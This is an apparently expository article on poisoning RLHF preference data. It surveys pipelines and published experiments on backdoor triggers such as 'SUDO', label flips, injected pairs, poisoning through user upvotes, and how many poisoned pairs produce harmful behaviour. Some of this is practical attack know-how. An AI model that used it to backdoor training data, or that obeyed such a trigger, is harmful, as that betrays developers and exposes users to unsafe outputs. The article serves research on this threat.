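# How much poisoned preference data it takes to change a model trained on human feedback

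## How poisoned comparisons reach a trained model

Developers usually use human judgments in the last stage of training a chatbot. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training on many thousands of these comparisons makes the model write more of what people preferred. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In preference poisoning, an attacker corrupts some of the comparisons by marking the worse answer as better, or adds specially written pairs, so that the trained model obeys harmful requests, praises a brand or does something else its developer did not want.

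Published experiments give different estimates of how many poisoned comparisons this takes. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that the attack failed on models trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF, until about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) put the minimum at 3% for a different goal, making a PPO-trained model write longer answers. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reported harmful behavior at 0.5% with DPO, a method that trains on the comparisons directly.

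The highest and lowest of these figures, 5% and 0.5%, come from the same public dataset of 42,537 comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic, and amount to roughly 2,100 and 212 poisoned pairs. The studies used different training methods. They also chose the pairs differently, since the 5% figure is for pairs picked at random and the 0.5% figure is for those expected to have the most influence. Separating the effects of these differences requires following the poisoned pairs through each stage of training.

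### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic training sequence, used for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and a pretrained language model learned to imitate them. The SFT model then wrote several answers to each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000, and contractors ranked them. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and it is through these pairs that poisoned data can enter training.

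Next comes the reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is usually the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a. Only the gap between the scores matters: a gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means that people should pick the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of a log loss over all pairs:

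loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If a clean reward model scores a pair correctly with a gap of 2, its loss on that pair is 0.13. Swapping the two labels raises the loss to 2.13, an increase exactly equal to the gap. Wang and colleagues use this identity to estimate how much a given swap would disturb a clean reward model, and they discard the most disruptive swaps to keep the attack inconspicuous. The slope of the loss determines how hard a pair pushes on the scores during training. At a gap of 2, the slope is about seven times as steep for the swapped pair as for the original, so a swapped label pushes hardest where the clean data have made the reward model most confident.

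The last stage trains the policy, the language model that will actually answer users. Its objective is

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's own answers. KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model, normally the SFT model. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the answer divided by the starting model's. The factor β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

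This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(reward / β)

With β at 0.1, raising an answer's reward by 0.5 multiplies its odds against a rival by about 148, so a modest change in scores can in principle cause a large change in behavior. But an answer that started with a probability of one in a million would still appear less than once in six thousand attempts. The formula also describes an ideal that real training only approaches. The algorithm determines how closely training approaches that ideal, and through which data.

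### What PPO, best-of-N and DPO do with the comparisons

In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the policy answers a prompt and receives a score from the reward model, minus the KL penalty. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This stage uses no preference pairs, and the 31,000 prompts OpenAI used for it in InstructGPT had no human labels. An attacker who poisoned the comparisons can therefore influence PPO only through the distorted scores and, if the developer reuses prompts from the comparison data, as Rando and Tramèr assume, through those prompts. The attacker cannot write the answers, so the poisoned reward model cannot reinforce the behavior the attacker wants if the policy never produces it.

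Best-of-N also depends on what the policy writes. For each prompt, the policy samples N answers, the reward model scores them, and the top one is kept. Some developers use this only to filter the model's answers to users. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, instead fine-tune the model on a dataset of the top answers and then repeat the procedure. The attacker influences which answer is kept. Suppose a poisoned reward model always ranks a certain kind of answer first, and the policy writes that kind 1% of the time. With 32 samples per prompt, such an answer will appear and be chosen for about 27% of prompts. The next round of training then teaches the policy to imitate those answers in full.

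DPO (direct preference optimization) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the exact solution above and turn it around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy: β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer over the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a Bradley–Terry comparison that extra term cancels, because both answers share the prompt. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy itself:

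loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

where π is the policy's probability for an answer and π₀ the starting model's. Each update raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, with the greatest weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. A poisoned pair looks like just such a mistake to a policy that has learned from clean data. More important, the attacker's preferred answer is now training material in its own right, and the policy need not stumble on it first. On mechanism alone, one would expect DPO to need less poison than PPO.

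That contrast is less clear in some of the experiments. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also ran supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the poisoned dataset, though they state that the attack works with clean fine-tuning data too. Baumgärtner and colleagues also included their poisoned answers in the supervised fine-tuning data. In such runs, the policy learns to imitate the attacker's text before the reward model has scored anything.

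Recent pipelines combine these stages differently. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of a longer post-training process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, a mathematical answer. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through SFT, then DPO, then this verifiable stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, note that GRPO, an algorithm common in the last stage, uses no outside preference labels when a fixed rule supplies the reward. In that case, poisoned comparisons cannot enter the stage directly, but it starts from a policy already shaped by DPO.

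### Kinds of attack

An always-on attack aims to change a model's answers to ordinary prompts. Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted a model that would mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Planned Parenthood, in a favorable or hostile light, whoever was asking. A triggered attack, or backdoor, aims to produce the behavior only when the prompt contains a certain signal. Rando and Tramèr added the word "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and marked the more harmful answer as better, aiming to train a model that stays safe unless someone types the word. Triggers can also be everyday language. In one version of their attack, Wang and colleagues wanted the model to give longer answers only to questions beginning with "How".

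Under the Bradley–Terry loss, an attacker should need less poisoned data if it contains a rare trigger. Suppose an attacker swaps 5% of the labels among pairs that are otherwise alike. The loss is then lowest when the reward model gives the honest choice a probability of 95%, which is a score gap of about 2.9 in its favor, so the attack weakens the preference without reversing it. But if the same 5% all contain a word found nowhere else in the data, every comparison with that word has the attacker's label, and the reward model can reverse its ranking there while staying accurate on everything else. A common word like "How" loses part of this advantage because honest comparisons contain it too.

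Attacks also differ in what the attacker can write. A label flip swaps the chosen and rejected answers of an existing pair, so the attacker can use only answers already in the dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) treats this restriction as the plausible case in practice, and notes that preference data are noisy even without an attacker, because annotators find the task hard and differ systematically from one another. Flipped labels can therefore be mistaken for honest errors. Attackers who can inject new pairs can also choose what the answers say. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model write answers that named the target in the desired tone, then added pairs in which such an answer was preferred to an existing rejected answer or to one that named the target in the opposite tone. The "SUDO" attack falls between the two, since it flips existing labels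 but also edits the prompts.

Wang and colleagues doubt that this editing is realistic, because annotators can typically only rank answers and a strange word is easy to find in a dataset. The first objection does not apply to the Anthropic data, because according to Rando and Tramèr the same annotator chose the prompt and ranked the answers. It does apply when a developer gives those two jobs to different people, and the second objection applies when a developer checks the data for strange words.

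An attacker who poisons only a small percentage of the data may still need access to all of it. To find the most influential pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean DPO model on the whole dataset and ranked the pairs by its scores. Wang and colleagues likewise assume the attacker can see every comparison before choosing which to flip. An annotator who sees only their own assignments could not carry out either procedure as described.

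### Who could supply the poison

Paid annotators are the most obvious source of poisoned comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. If they had shared the labeling equally, each would have produced 2.5% of it. Poisoning 0.5% of the data would then have taken a fifth of one contractor's work, and poisoning 5% would have taken all the work of two.

Poisoned comparisons can also enter through public datasets. Comparisons are expensive to collect, and Baumgärtner and colleagues say that reusing published ones is common practice. One of the two datasets they poisoned, Stanford Human Preferences, derives its labels from Reddit votes. In other datasets, no human judged many of the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in OLMo 3's DPO data in which a large model wrote the chosen answer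 and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. To poison such pairs, an attacker would have to tamper with the models, the prompts or the files.

Poisoned feedback can also come from users. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A user chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the answer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) describe how an attacker can get around this limit by asking the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a false one, then upvoting the false one whenever it appears.

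### Doses and responses

Comparing such different attacks requires a few terms from toxicology. The dose, or poisoning rate, is the share of a dataset that the attacker controls. One attack can have a different dose in each dataset, so the dataset should be stated. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected 3,500 pairs into the roughly 349,000 of Stanford Human Preferences, a dose of 1%. They also put 2,000 of the poisoned answers into the supervised fine-tuning set. That set held one answer for each of about 39,000 prompts, so the dose there was 5.1%. The number of poisoned examples should appear with the percentage, because researchers have not settled whether the share or the count matters more.

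The response is the measured change in a trained model at a given dose. Researchers can measure it in the reward model, for example by counting how often it scores the attacker's answer higher, or in the finished policy. The usual measures for a policy are the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that produce the attacker's behavior, and the average score from a reward model trained on unpoisoned data. A strong response in the reward model does not guarantee one in the policy, because training may not lead the policy to the behavior that the reward model scores highly.

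A dose-response curve gives the response at several doses, including zero, with everything else held fixed. The threshold is the lowest tested dose at which the response passes a stated level, so it depends on the level the researchers choose and the doses they test. Wang and colleagues tested doses of 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and counted the attack as working when the poisoned model gave the longer answer on more than half of the test prompts. The lowest dose that met this criterion was 3%, so the attack starts working at a dose above 1% and no higher than 3%. A stricter criterion would have given a higher threshold from the same curve, so two studies can report different thresholds even when their curves are the same.

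## How the reward model responds to small doses

Rando and Tramèr tested their poisoned reward models before training any policy on them, so their results give a dose-response curve for the reward model alone. They built the reward models from LLaMA-2, a family of open language models from Meta, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). They trained these models on the harmless-base part of the Anthropic comparisons, in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two answers. At each dose, they picked pairs at random, added "SUDO" to the prompts and swapped the labels.

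They then scored about 2,200 held-out pairs twice, once as written and once with "SUDO" added to every prompt. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that annotators marked as less harmful. The attacker wants accuracy to stay high on ordinary prompts and fall on triggered ones. Below 50%, the reward model scores the more harmful answer higher in most pairs.

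| Dose | Poisoned pairs (approx.) | 7B, ordinary | 7B, triggered | 13B, ordinary | 13B, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,126 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
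| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The first 212 poisoned pairs lower each model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger by about 31 points, and the next 4,000 or so lower it by only another 15 to 17. Accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changes at any dose, so a developer who checked the reward model on ordinary held-out pairs would not notice the poisoning.

The curve flattens because accuracy is close to its floor. A model that ranks 74% of ordinary pairs correctly would drop to 26% if the trigger reversed every ranking, and the 7B model is at 27.2% with a 10% dose. If the trigger is equally likely to reverse right and wrong rankings, it reverses roughly two thirds of them at the smallest dose, where accuracy is 42.5%, and about 95% at a 5% dose.

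The lowest dose is 212 pairs, which the paper's tables give as 0.5% of the dataset. One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.05%, which would be 21 pairs. The paper's headline figure for this dose, a fall from 75% to 44%, matches the average of the two model sizes.

Rando and Tramèr also looked at each pair's margin, which is the safer answer's score minus the more harmful answer's. In a clean reward model, a pair's margin with the trigger closely follows its margin without it. Poisoning makes this relationship negative, and larger doses make it more strongly negative. The poisoned model scores the more harmful answer higher when "SUDO" appears, in the pairs where it most confidently favors the safer answer on ordinary prompts.

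### Choosing the pairs and the trigger

Choosing carefully which pairs to poison helps the attacker little. In one variant, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the pairs where a clean 7B reward model scored the safe and harmful answers furthest apart. In another, they poisoned only conversations about a single topic, such as murder. They judged both to be about as effective as random selection, and at a 5% dose all three give a triggered accuracy between 28% and 29%.

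At lower doses the differences are larger, but their direction varies. With 0.5% poison, triggered accuracy is 49.1% for the most harmful pairs and 54.4% for the single topic, against 42.5% for random pairs, so careful selection did worse. The single topic may have done poorly because 212 conversations about murder teach a reward model little about what "SUDO" should mean in a conversation about theft. At 3%, careful selection did better, with 29.0% for the most harmful pairs and 30.2% for the single topic, against 38.2% for random pairs. But the 38.2% may be a fluke, since the 13B model reached 29.5% with random pairs at the same dose.

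The wording of the trigger mattered little too. Six other strings, including a single dollar sign and "BeHarmfulNow", produced similar curves in 7B models.

Rando and Tramèr report no repeat runs for any of these figures. With 2,200 test pairs, sampling error alone is about two points either way, and the random choice of pairs to poison adds more. The size of that added variation is unknown for reward models, but it can be large in supervised fine-tuning. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) found that poison sets of the same size, with the same trigger and target behavior, gave attack success rates from 3% to 80% on an 8B LLaMA-3 model. The steep drop at 0.5% appears in both model sizes and is far too large to be test-set noise, but the changes between 1% and 4% are less certain. Sanderson and colleagues have since flipped triggered labels in the same data with Llama-3 and Qwen3 models, but they report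 results only for the finished policies, so their work can't confirm or correct this curve.

### Why 212 pairs are enough

The 212 poisoned pairs make up 0.5% of the training data, but they are the only pairs that contain "SUDO". This gives a rare trigger an advantage over flips scattered at random.

Suppose that annotators who see a certain kind of pair prefer answer A 75% of the time. Disagreement on this scale is normal: Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite agreement rates of 73% and 76% from earlier annotation projects. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a reward model that fits these labels perfectly gives A a lead equal to the log-odds, ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. An attacker now flips a random share f of the labels. Some flips hit votes for A and others hit votes for B, so the new share for A is

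0.75 × (1 − f) + 0.25 × f

Its distance from an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2f.

| Labels flipped among pairs of this kind | Share favoring A | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 1.10 |
| 0.5% | 74.75% | 1.09 |
| 5% | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 25% | −1.10 |

An attacker who flips 5% of the labels at random leaves A with most of its lead, and would have to flip half of them to erase the preference. The last row applies to triggered pairs at every dose, because the attacker has flipped all of their labels. A reward model that fits both groups gives A a lead of 1.10 on ordinary prompts and a deficit of 1.10 on triggered ones. The same 212 flips scattered at random would have moved the gap only from 1.10 to 1.09. The last row also explains why triggered accuracy stops near 27% instead of falling to zero. Flipping every label swaps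 the majority and minority among annotators but doesn't remove their disagreement.

The table describes a perfect fit, and training on 212 examples evidently falls short of one, since accuracy at that dose is still 15 points above the floor. Getting closer may depend more on the number of triggered examples than on their share of the dataset, because the size of the dataset does not affect the last row. Rando and Tramèr used the same 42,537 pairs throughout, so share and number rose together, and we cannot tell from their results which matters more.

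By the same calculation, an attacker who used a common trigger would have to flip many more labels. Suppose the trigger word appears in 10% of the Anthropic prompts, or about 4,250 pairs. Flipping 212 of those pairs changes only 5% of the labels in the group and leaves a gap of 0.97. To reverse the preference, the attacker would have to flip more than half of the group, which is about 5% of the whole dataset.

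Poisoning also works better when the triggered labels are wrong. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) poisoned LLM judges, language models that grade answers and can do the same job as a reward model. A one-token trigger in 1% of the training data, about 1,000 examples, tripled the score of the attacker's model. At a dose of 10%, an attacker who could only add the trigger to answers that already had top grades inflated scores by 20%. An attacker who could choose low-graded answers, add the trigger and change the grade to the maximum raised scores from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. The second attack is stronger because only the trigger accounts for the top grades, so the judge learns to rely on it, whereas in the first attack the quality of the answers already accounts for them.

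The trigger for these judges is in the answer. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes reward models with the same kind of backdoor. The trigger's placement could matter later in training, because a policy can write the trigger into its own answers and raise its score on any prompt, but it cannot add "SUDO" to a user's question.

### What random flips do

Experiments with random flips fit the calculation fairly well. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%. These percentages slightly overstate the models' performance, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. A reward model with a peak accuracy of 70% that kept 79% of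 it would be right only 55% of the time. Still, the models mostly ranked responses the same way, but with less confidence. Their predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, as they should if flips shrink a preference without reversing it.

Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured this loss of confidence at several doses, using the full Anthropic dataset of 160,800 training pairs and two fairly small reward models, built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). Accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%, where DeBERTa did no better than chance. The average margin shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halved with 16% of labels flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2. The calculation above puts the halving point at 23%.

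As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 50%, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing. Confident mistakes did not become more common, so the model did not learn the opposite preference. By contrast, in the "SUDO" experiment, poisoning half a percent of the data reversed most rankings when the trigger was present.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, of 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with 25% random noise, 75.7% with 50% and 53.2% with 100%. "Noise" here must mean replacing a label with a random one. If half the labels had been flipped, the reward model should have learned nothing, and flipping all of them would have taught it the reverse preference instead of leaving its accuracy close to guessing. About half of the random replacements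 still favor the original answer, so 50% noise corresponds to roughly 25% flips, a dose at which the calculation also leaves the ranking intact.

When there is no trigger, the choice of which pairs to flip can matter a good deal. Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, and the resulting DeBERTa model disagreed with the clean one on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins led to 23% disagreement, little more than the 20% from random flips. Wu's explanation is that pairs with small margins contribute most to what a reward model learns. In these results, flips did not do the most damage where the model was most confident, even though the slope of the loss is steepest there. The slope describes the push from one pair at one moment, and the outcome of training also depends on the other pairs.

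### Flips aimed at one answer

An attacker can also concentrate flips without a trigger by choosing pairs that resemble one another. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to move a single answer to the top or bottom of the reward model's ranking. They chose to promote the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest, which made the task hard. To promote an answer, they looked for pairs in which the losing answer was similar to it, either in its score or in the reward model's internal representation of the text. They then flipped the closest matches, so that answers similar to the target won instead.

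Wu and colleagues trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a safety dataset of about 30,000 comparisons. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough for 100% success in both directions, with little loss of overall accuracy. They attribute this largely to repetition in the data. The dataset uses a limited set of prompts and answers, so many answers are identical or nearly so, and a few dozen flips can change much of the evidence about the target.

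This dose is lower than any in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, but it affects only one answer and its near-copies, whereas "SUDO" reverses rankings across all kinds of harmful prompts. The result also comes from a single training run, though the effect did carry over to a policy. After RLHF with a reward model poisoned to promote a randomly chosen answer, the policy chose that answer 93% of the time at a 1% dose and 99% at 5%, compared with less than 1% without the attack.

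Wu and colleagues often needed more poison outside language models, where they averaged five runs per experiment. With Amazon product ratings, a 1% dose gave 60–70% success and a 5% dose gave 100%. For promotion attacks on simulated robots, a 10% dose gave about 90% success with one robot and just over 50% with two others. In Atari games, the best promotion attack reached nearly 50% success at a 5% dose. On the Amazon data, the attack needed twice the dose to reach 100% success against a simple linear reward model as against a neural network. A figure like 0.3% therefore applies to one dataset and one target, and is weak evidence about reward models in general.

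An attacker can target a topic instead of a family of similar answers. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and flips some or all of their labels. If the topic made up 1% of the dataset, flipping just over half of its labels would reverse the preference on that topic while changing about 0.5% of the dataset.

### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

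Pairwise accuracy records which answer scored higher but not by how much, while PPO trains on the scores themselves. A gap of 0.05 in favor of a harmful answer counts as one error, and so does a gap of 0.5. But with β at 0.1, the smaller gap multiplies the harmful answer's odds by only about 1.6, and the larger one multiplies them by 148. Rando and Tramèr's plots show that margins grow in the wrong direction as the dose rises, but they normalized the margins first, so the plots don't give the gaps in reward units needed to estimate how strongly the scores would push a policy toward harmful answers.

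A reward model can also be more damaged than its accuracy suggests. In Wu's DeBERTa model, the average margin had halved by the time accuracy had fallen by 1 to 2.5 points. With 50% of the preferences flipped, accuracy was no better than chance, but longer answers tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Training a policy on those scores would favor longer answers, whether or not the annotators preferred them.

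The test also omits the policy's own answers, which the reward model has to score during PPO. Every test pair contains two answers from the Anthropic dataset, one marked as more harmful, and the reward model only has to rank them. The policy's answers may look quite different because, as Rando and Tramèr point out, the answers in their data did not come from the models they were training.

Several experiments have found that changes in how a model ranks answers do not always carry over fully to the answers a policy writes. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model with higher accuracy on safety comparisons did not necessarily produce a safer policy. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result with DPO, where the policy itself learns the ranking. Models trained with 10% poisoned pairs learned the poisoned preference, but it carried over only partially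 to the answers they wrote for new prompts. In Rando and Tramèr's study, the 7B reward models at 4% and 5% poison differed by only two points in triggered accuracy, yet the harmful behavior emerged in PPO-trained policies only at 5%.

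## When PPO learns a triggered harmful behavior

A reward model that prefers harmful answers after "SUDO" has no effect on users until a policy learns from its scores. PPO trains the policy on the scores its own answers receive, and the effect of the poisoned data can weaken at each step.

### From a poisoned score to a changed policy

Rando and Tramèr reused the comparison prompts for PPO, so the dose also determines how often the trigger appears during PPO training. In one epoch (a single pass through the prompts), it appears 212 times at a 0.5% dose and 2,126 times at 5%. On the other prompts, the poisoned reward model scores answers much as a clean one would, so PPO makes the policy more harmless.

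The policy then writes an answer, and the reversed scores can reinforce only the harmful answers it writes to triggered prompts. If it complies with harmful requests 1% of the time and answers each prompt once, an epoch will include about two such answers at a 0.5% dose and about 21 at a 5% dose.

Next, PPO compares the answer's score with the average score that the policy earns on the prompt. Suppose the policy gives a harmful answer with probability p and otherwise refuses, and the poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer h points higher. The harmful answer is then (1 − p)h above the average, and the refusal is ph below it. On average, the update raises the log-odds of a harmful answer in proportion to

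p(1 − p) × h

When h is 1, this push is 0.25 if the policy complies half the time and only 0.01 if it complies once in a hundred attempts. In the second case, nearly every sampled answer is a refusal, and a refusal's score is so close to the average that the update changes almost nothing.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. A prompt's expected gradient, which sets the size and direction of the update, shrinks towards zero when the policy's answers to that prompt all score about the same, even if a much better answer exists. The result applies to PPO. They expect this to happen, for example, when training tries to reverse something the model already does, such as refusing. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve the problem. It rescales the update for a whole batch of prompts, so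 a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little compared with the others.

Finally, the KL penalty pulls the policy back more strongly as harmful answers become more common. Under the exact solution given earlier, an answer that starts at 1% reaches 50% only if its lead h is at least β × ln 99. This is about 0.46 when β is 0.1 and 1.4 when β is 0.3, the value Sanderson and colleagues used for PPO. With a smaller lead, the policy still refuses most of the time, however long training lasts.

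These steps can turn a small difference in dose into a large difference in behavior, because the push grows as harmful answers become more common. Take the two-answer policy again, ignore the KL penalty, and let harmful answers start at 1%. Set the learning rate so that one epoch at a 5% dose brings them to exactly 50%. With the same h and the same learning rate, the other doses end as follows:

| Dose | Harmful answers to triggered prompts after one epoch |
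|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 2.7% |
| 4% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 99% |

Poisoning 4% of the data supplies four fifths of the push toward harmful answers, but the policy still refuses 94% of the time. The initial rate of harmful answers matters just as much. If it were 10% instead of 1%, it would reach 50% in about an eighth of the time. Real PPO limits the size of each update and adjusts billions of shared parameters, so the sketch cannot predict where a threshold will fall. It does show that the policy's behavior can change sharply as the share of poisoned data grows, even if the reward model changes gradually.

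### What happened to the policies

Rando and Tramèr trained LLaMA-2 policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters for one epoch of PPO, using 7B reward models for both sizes to save compute. They tested the policies on 224 random prompts from the held-out data, giving each prompt once as written and once with "SUDO" at the end.

The policies generated answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This makes a threshold look sharper, because less probable tokens never appear in the answers. In the sketch above, greedy decoding would show no harmful answers at a 4% dose and almost only harmful answers at 10%. A clean 7B reward model then scored the answers. Rando and Tramèr deleted "SUDO" from the prompts before this scoring, so that any difference in scores had to come from the answers.

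Without poison, policies trained with PPO scored well above the SFT models on the clean reward model, and adding "SUDO" made no difference. In both sizes of policy, the backdoor appeared at 5% poison and became stronger at 10%. Average scores on ordinary prompts stayed about the same at every dose. Rando and Tramèr plot the distributions of scores and do not set a success rate that a policy must reach to count as backdoored, so the 5% threshold comes from their reading of those plots.

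The paper also prints answers to eight randomly chosen prompts at doses of 1%, 4%, 5% and 10%. With "SUDO" added, neither policy complies with any of the eight requests at 1% or 4%. At 5%, the 13B policy complies with all eight. The 7B policy refuses one, about sedating a grandmother, and some of its other answers are evasive or incoherent, including one that turns into an endless list of drugs.

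At 10% poisoning, both policies endorse nearly everything, but often in a few words. The 13B policy answers four of the eight requests with only "Sure thing!" A clean reward model can score such a reply as very harmful even though it doesn't help the user, so a backdoor that scores as stronger on this measure is not always more useful to an attacker.

The answers to ordinary prompts also change, which the average score doesn't show. With 10% of the data poisoned, the 7B policy answers all eight ordinary prompts with an ellipsis, and the 13B policy does so for seven. At 4%, the 7B policy answers almost every request, triggered or not, with "Please don't do this" or a close variant. The unpoisoned 7B policy mostly replies "Sorry, what?" Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training could degenerate into very short or very long answers. To limit this, they tuned the KL coefficient and the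 number of training iterations, and added examples of degenerate text to the reward model's data as rejected answers.

Each run evidently converged on its own stock phrases, so the runs differ in more than the dose. The threshold between 4% and 5% corresponds to 425 poisoned pairs, and without repeat runs we cannot tell how much the threshold varies by chance.

Five later models give some idea of how much results vary. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, trained five LLaMA-2 7B policies for a contest to find hidden triggers. They used the same method and a 25% dose, about 10,500 pairs, and gave each model its own trigger. The high dose was meant to guarantee strong backdoors, and all five models had one. On the contest's validation prompts, the average score from a clean reward model was between 1.9 and 3.3 without the trigger and between −5.1 and −12.1 with it. The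 drop ranged from 7.6 to 14.9 points, about a twofold difference, even though the model, method and dose were the same. The difference came from the choice of trigger, chance or both. If the response varies as much at 4% or 5%, a second set of runs could easily put the threshold at a different dose.

### What supervised fine-tuning contributed

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models on the 5% and 10% poisoned datasets with supervised fine-tuning alone. These models did not produce harmful answers to new prompts containing the trigger. The same data created a general backdoor once PPO was added, so they conclude that PPO makes the backdoor general.

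This is a fair reading of Rando and Tramèr's own runs, but it does not hold for supervised fine-tuning in general. Sanderson and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning alone, on newer models, to create a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of held-out harmful requests. Their poisoned answers were written to comply with such requests. Rando and Tramèr could only promote whichever of two existing answers the annotators had judged more harmful, and in the Anthropic data the difference can be slight. In one pair that Sanderson and colleagues print, the user asks how to ambush Joe Biden, and the annotator preferred an answer claiming to have no idea over one that remarks on how serious the question is. Swapping those labels teaches a model very little about compliance, whether it imitates the chosen answer or learns a score from the comparison.

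### Attacks that work at 3%

Poisoning 3% of the preference data, or 1,276 pairs, did not produce the triggered harmful behavior under the standard procedure. Rando and Tramèr then changed one part of the procedure at a time, using 7B policies.

A second epoch of PPO made the attack succeed, but less fully than a 5% dose in one epoch. The numbers of triggered prompts are worth comparing:

| Dose | PPO epochs | Triggered prompts seen | Backdoor |
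|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 1,276 | No |
| 4% | 1 | 1,701 | Not in the published answers |
| 5% | 1 | 2,126 | Yes |
| 3% | 2 | 2,552 | Yes, but weaker than at 5% |
| 10% | 1 | 4,253 | Yes, the strongest |

Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training. In support, the policy trained at 3% for two epochs had a weaker result than the policy at 5%, even though it saw 20% more triggered prompts. But the two policies also learned from different reward models. The 3% reward model had a triggered accuracy of 38%, against 28% at 5%, and its reversed scores were less confident. In the two-answer sketch, the push depends on the number of triggered prompts multiplied by h. If h at 3% was less than five sixths of its value at 5%, the sketch would give the same order of results even if the rate had no separate effect. The experiment therefore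 shows that the number of triggered prompts alone is not enough to predict the outcome, but it doesn't show what else is needed.

Restricting the attack to one topic also made 3% sufficient. When all the poisoned conversations were about murder, the policy produced harmful answers to triggered prompts on that subject, but seldom on others. Choosing influential pairs does not seem to have similarly reduced the amount of poisoned data needed. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, the conference version of their study, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) contrast their success in selecting pairs for DPO with the lack of any gain when Rando and Tramèr picked the pairs with the largest reward gap.

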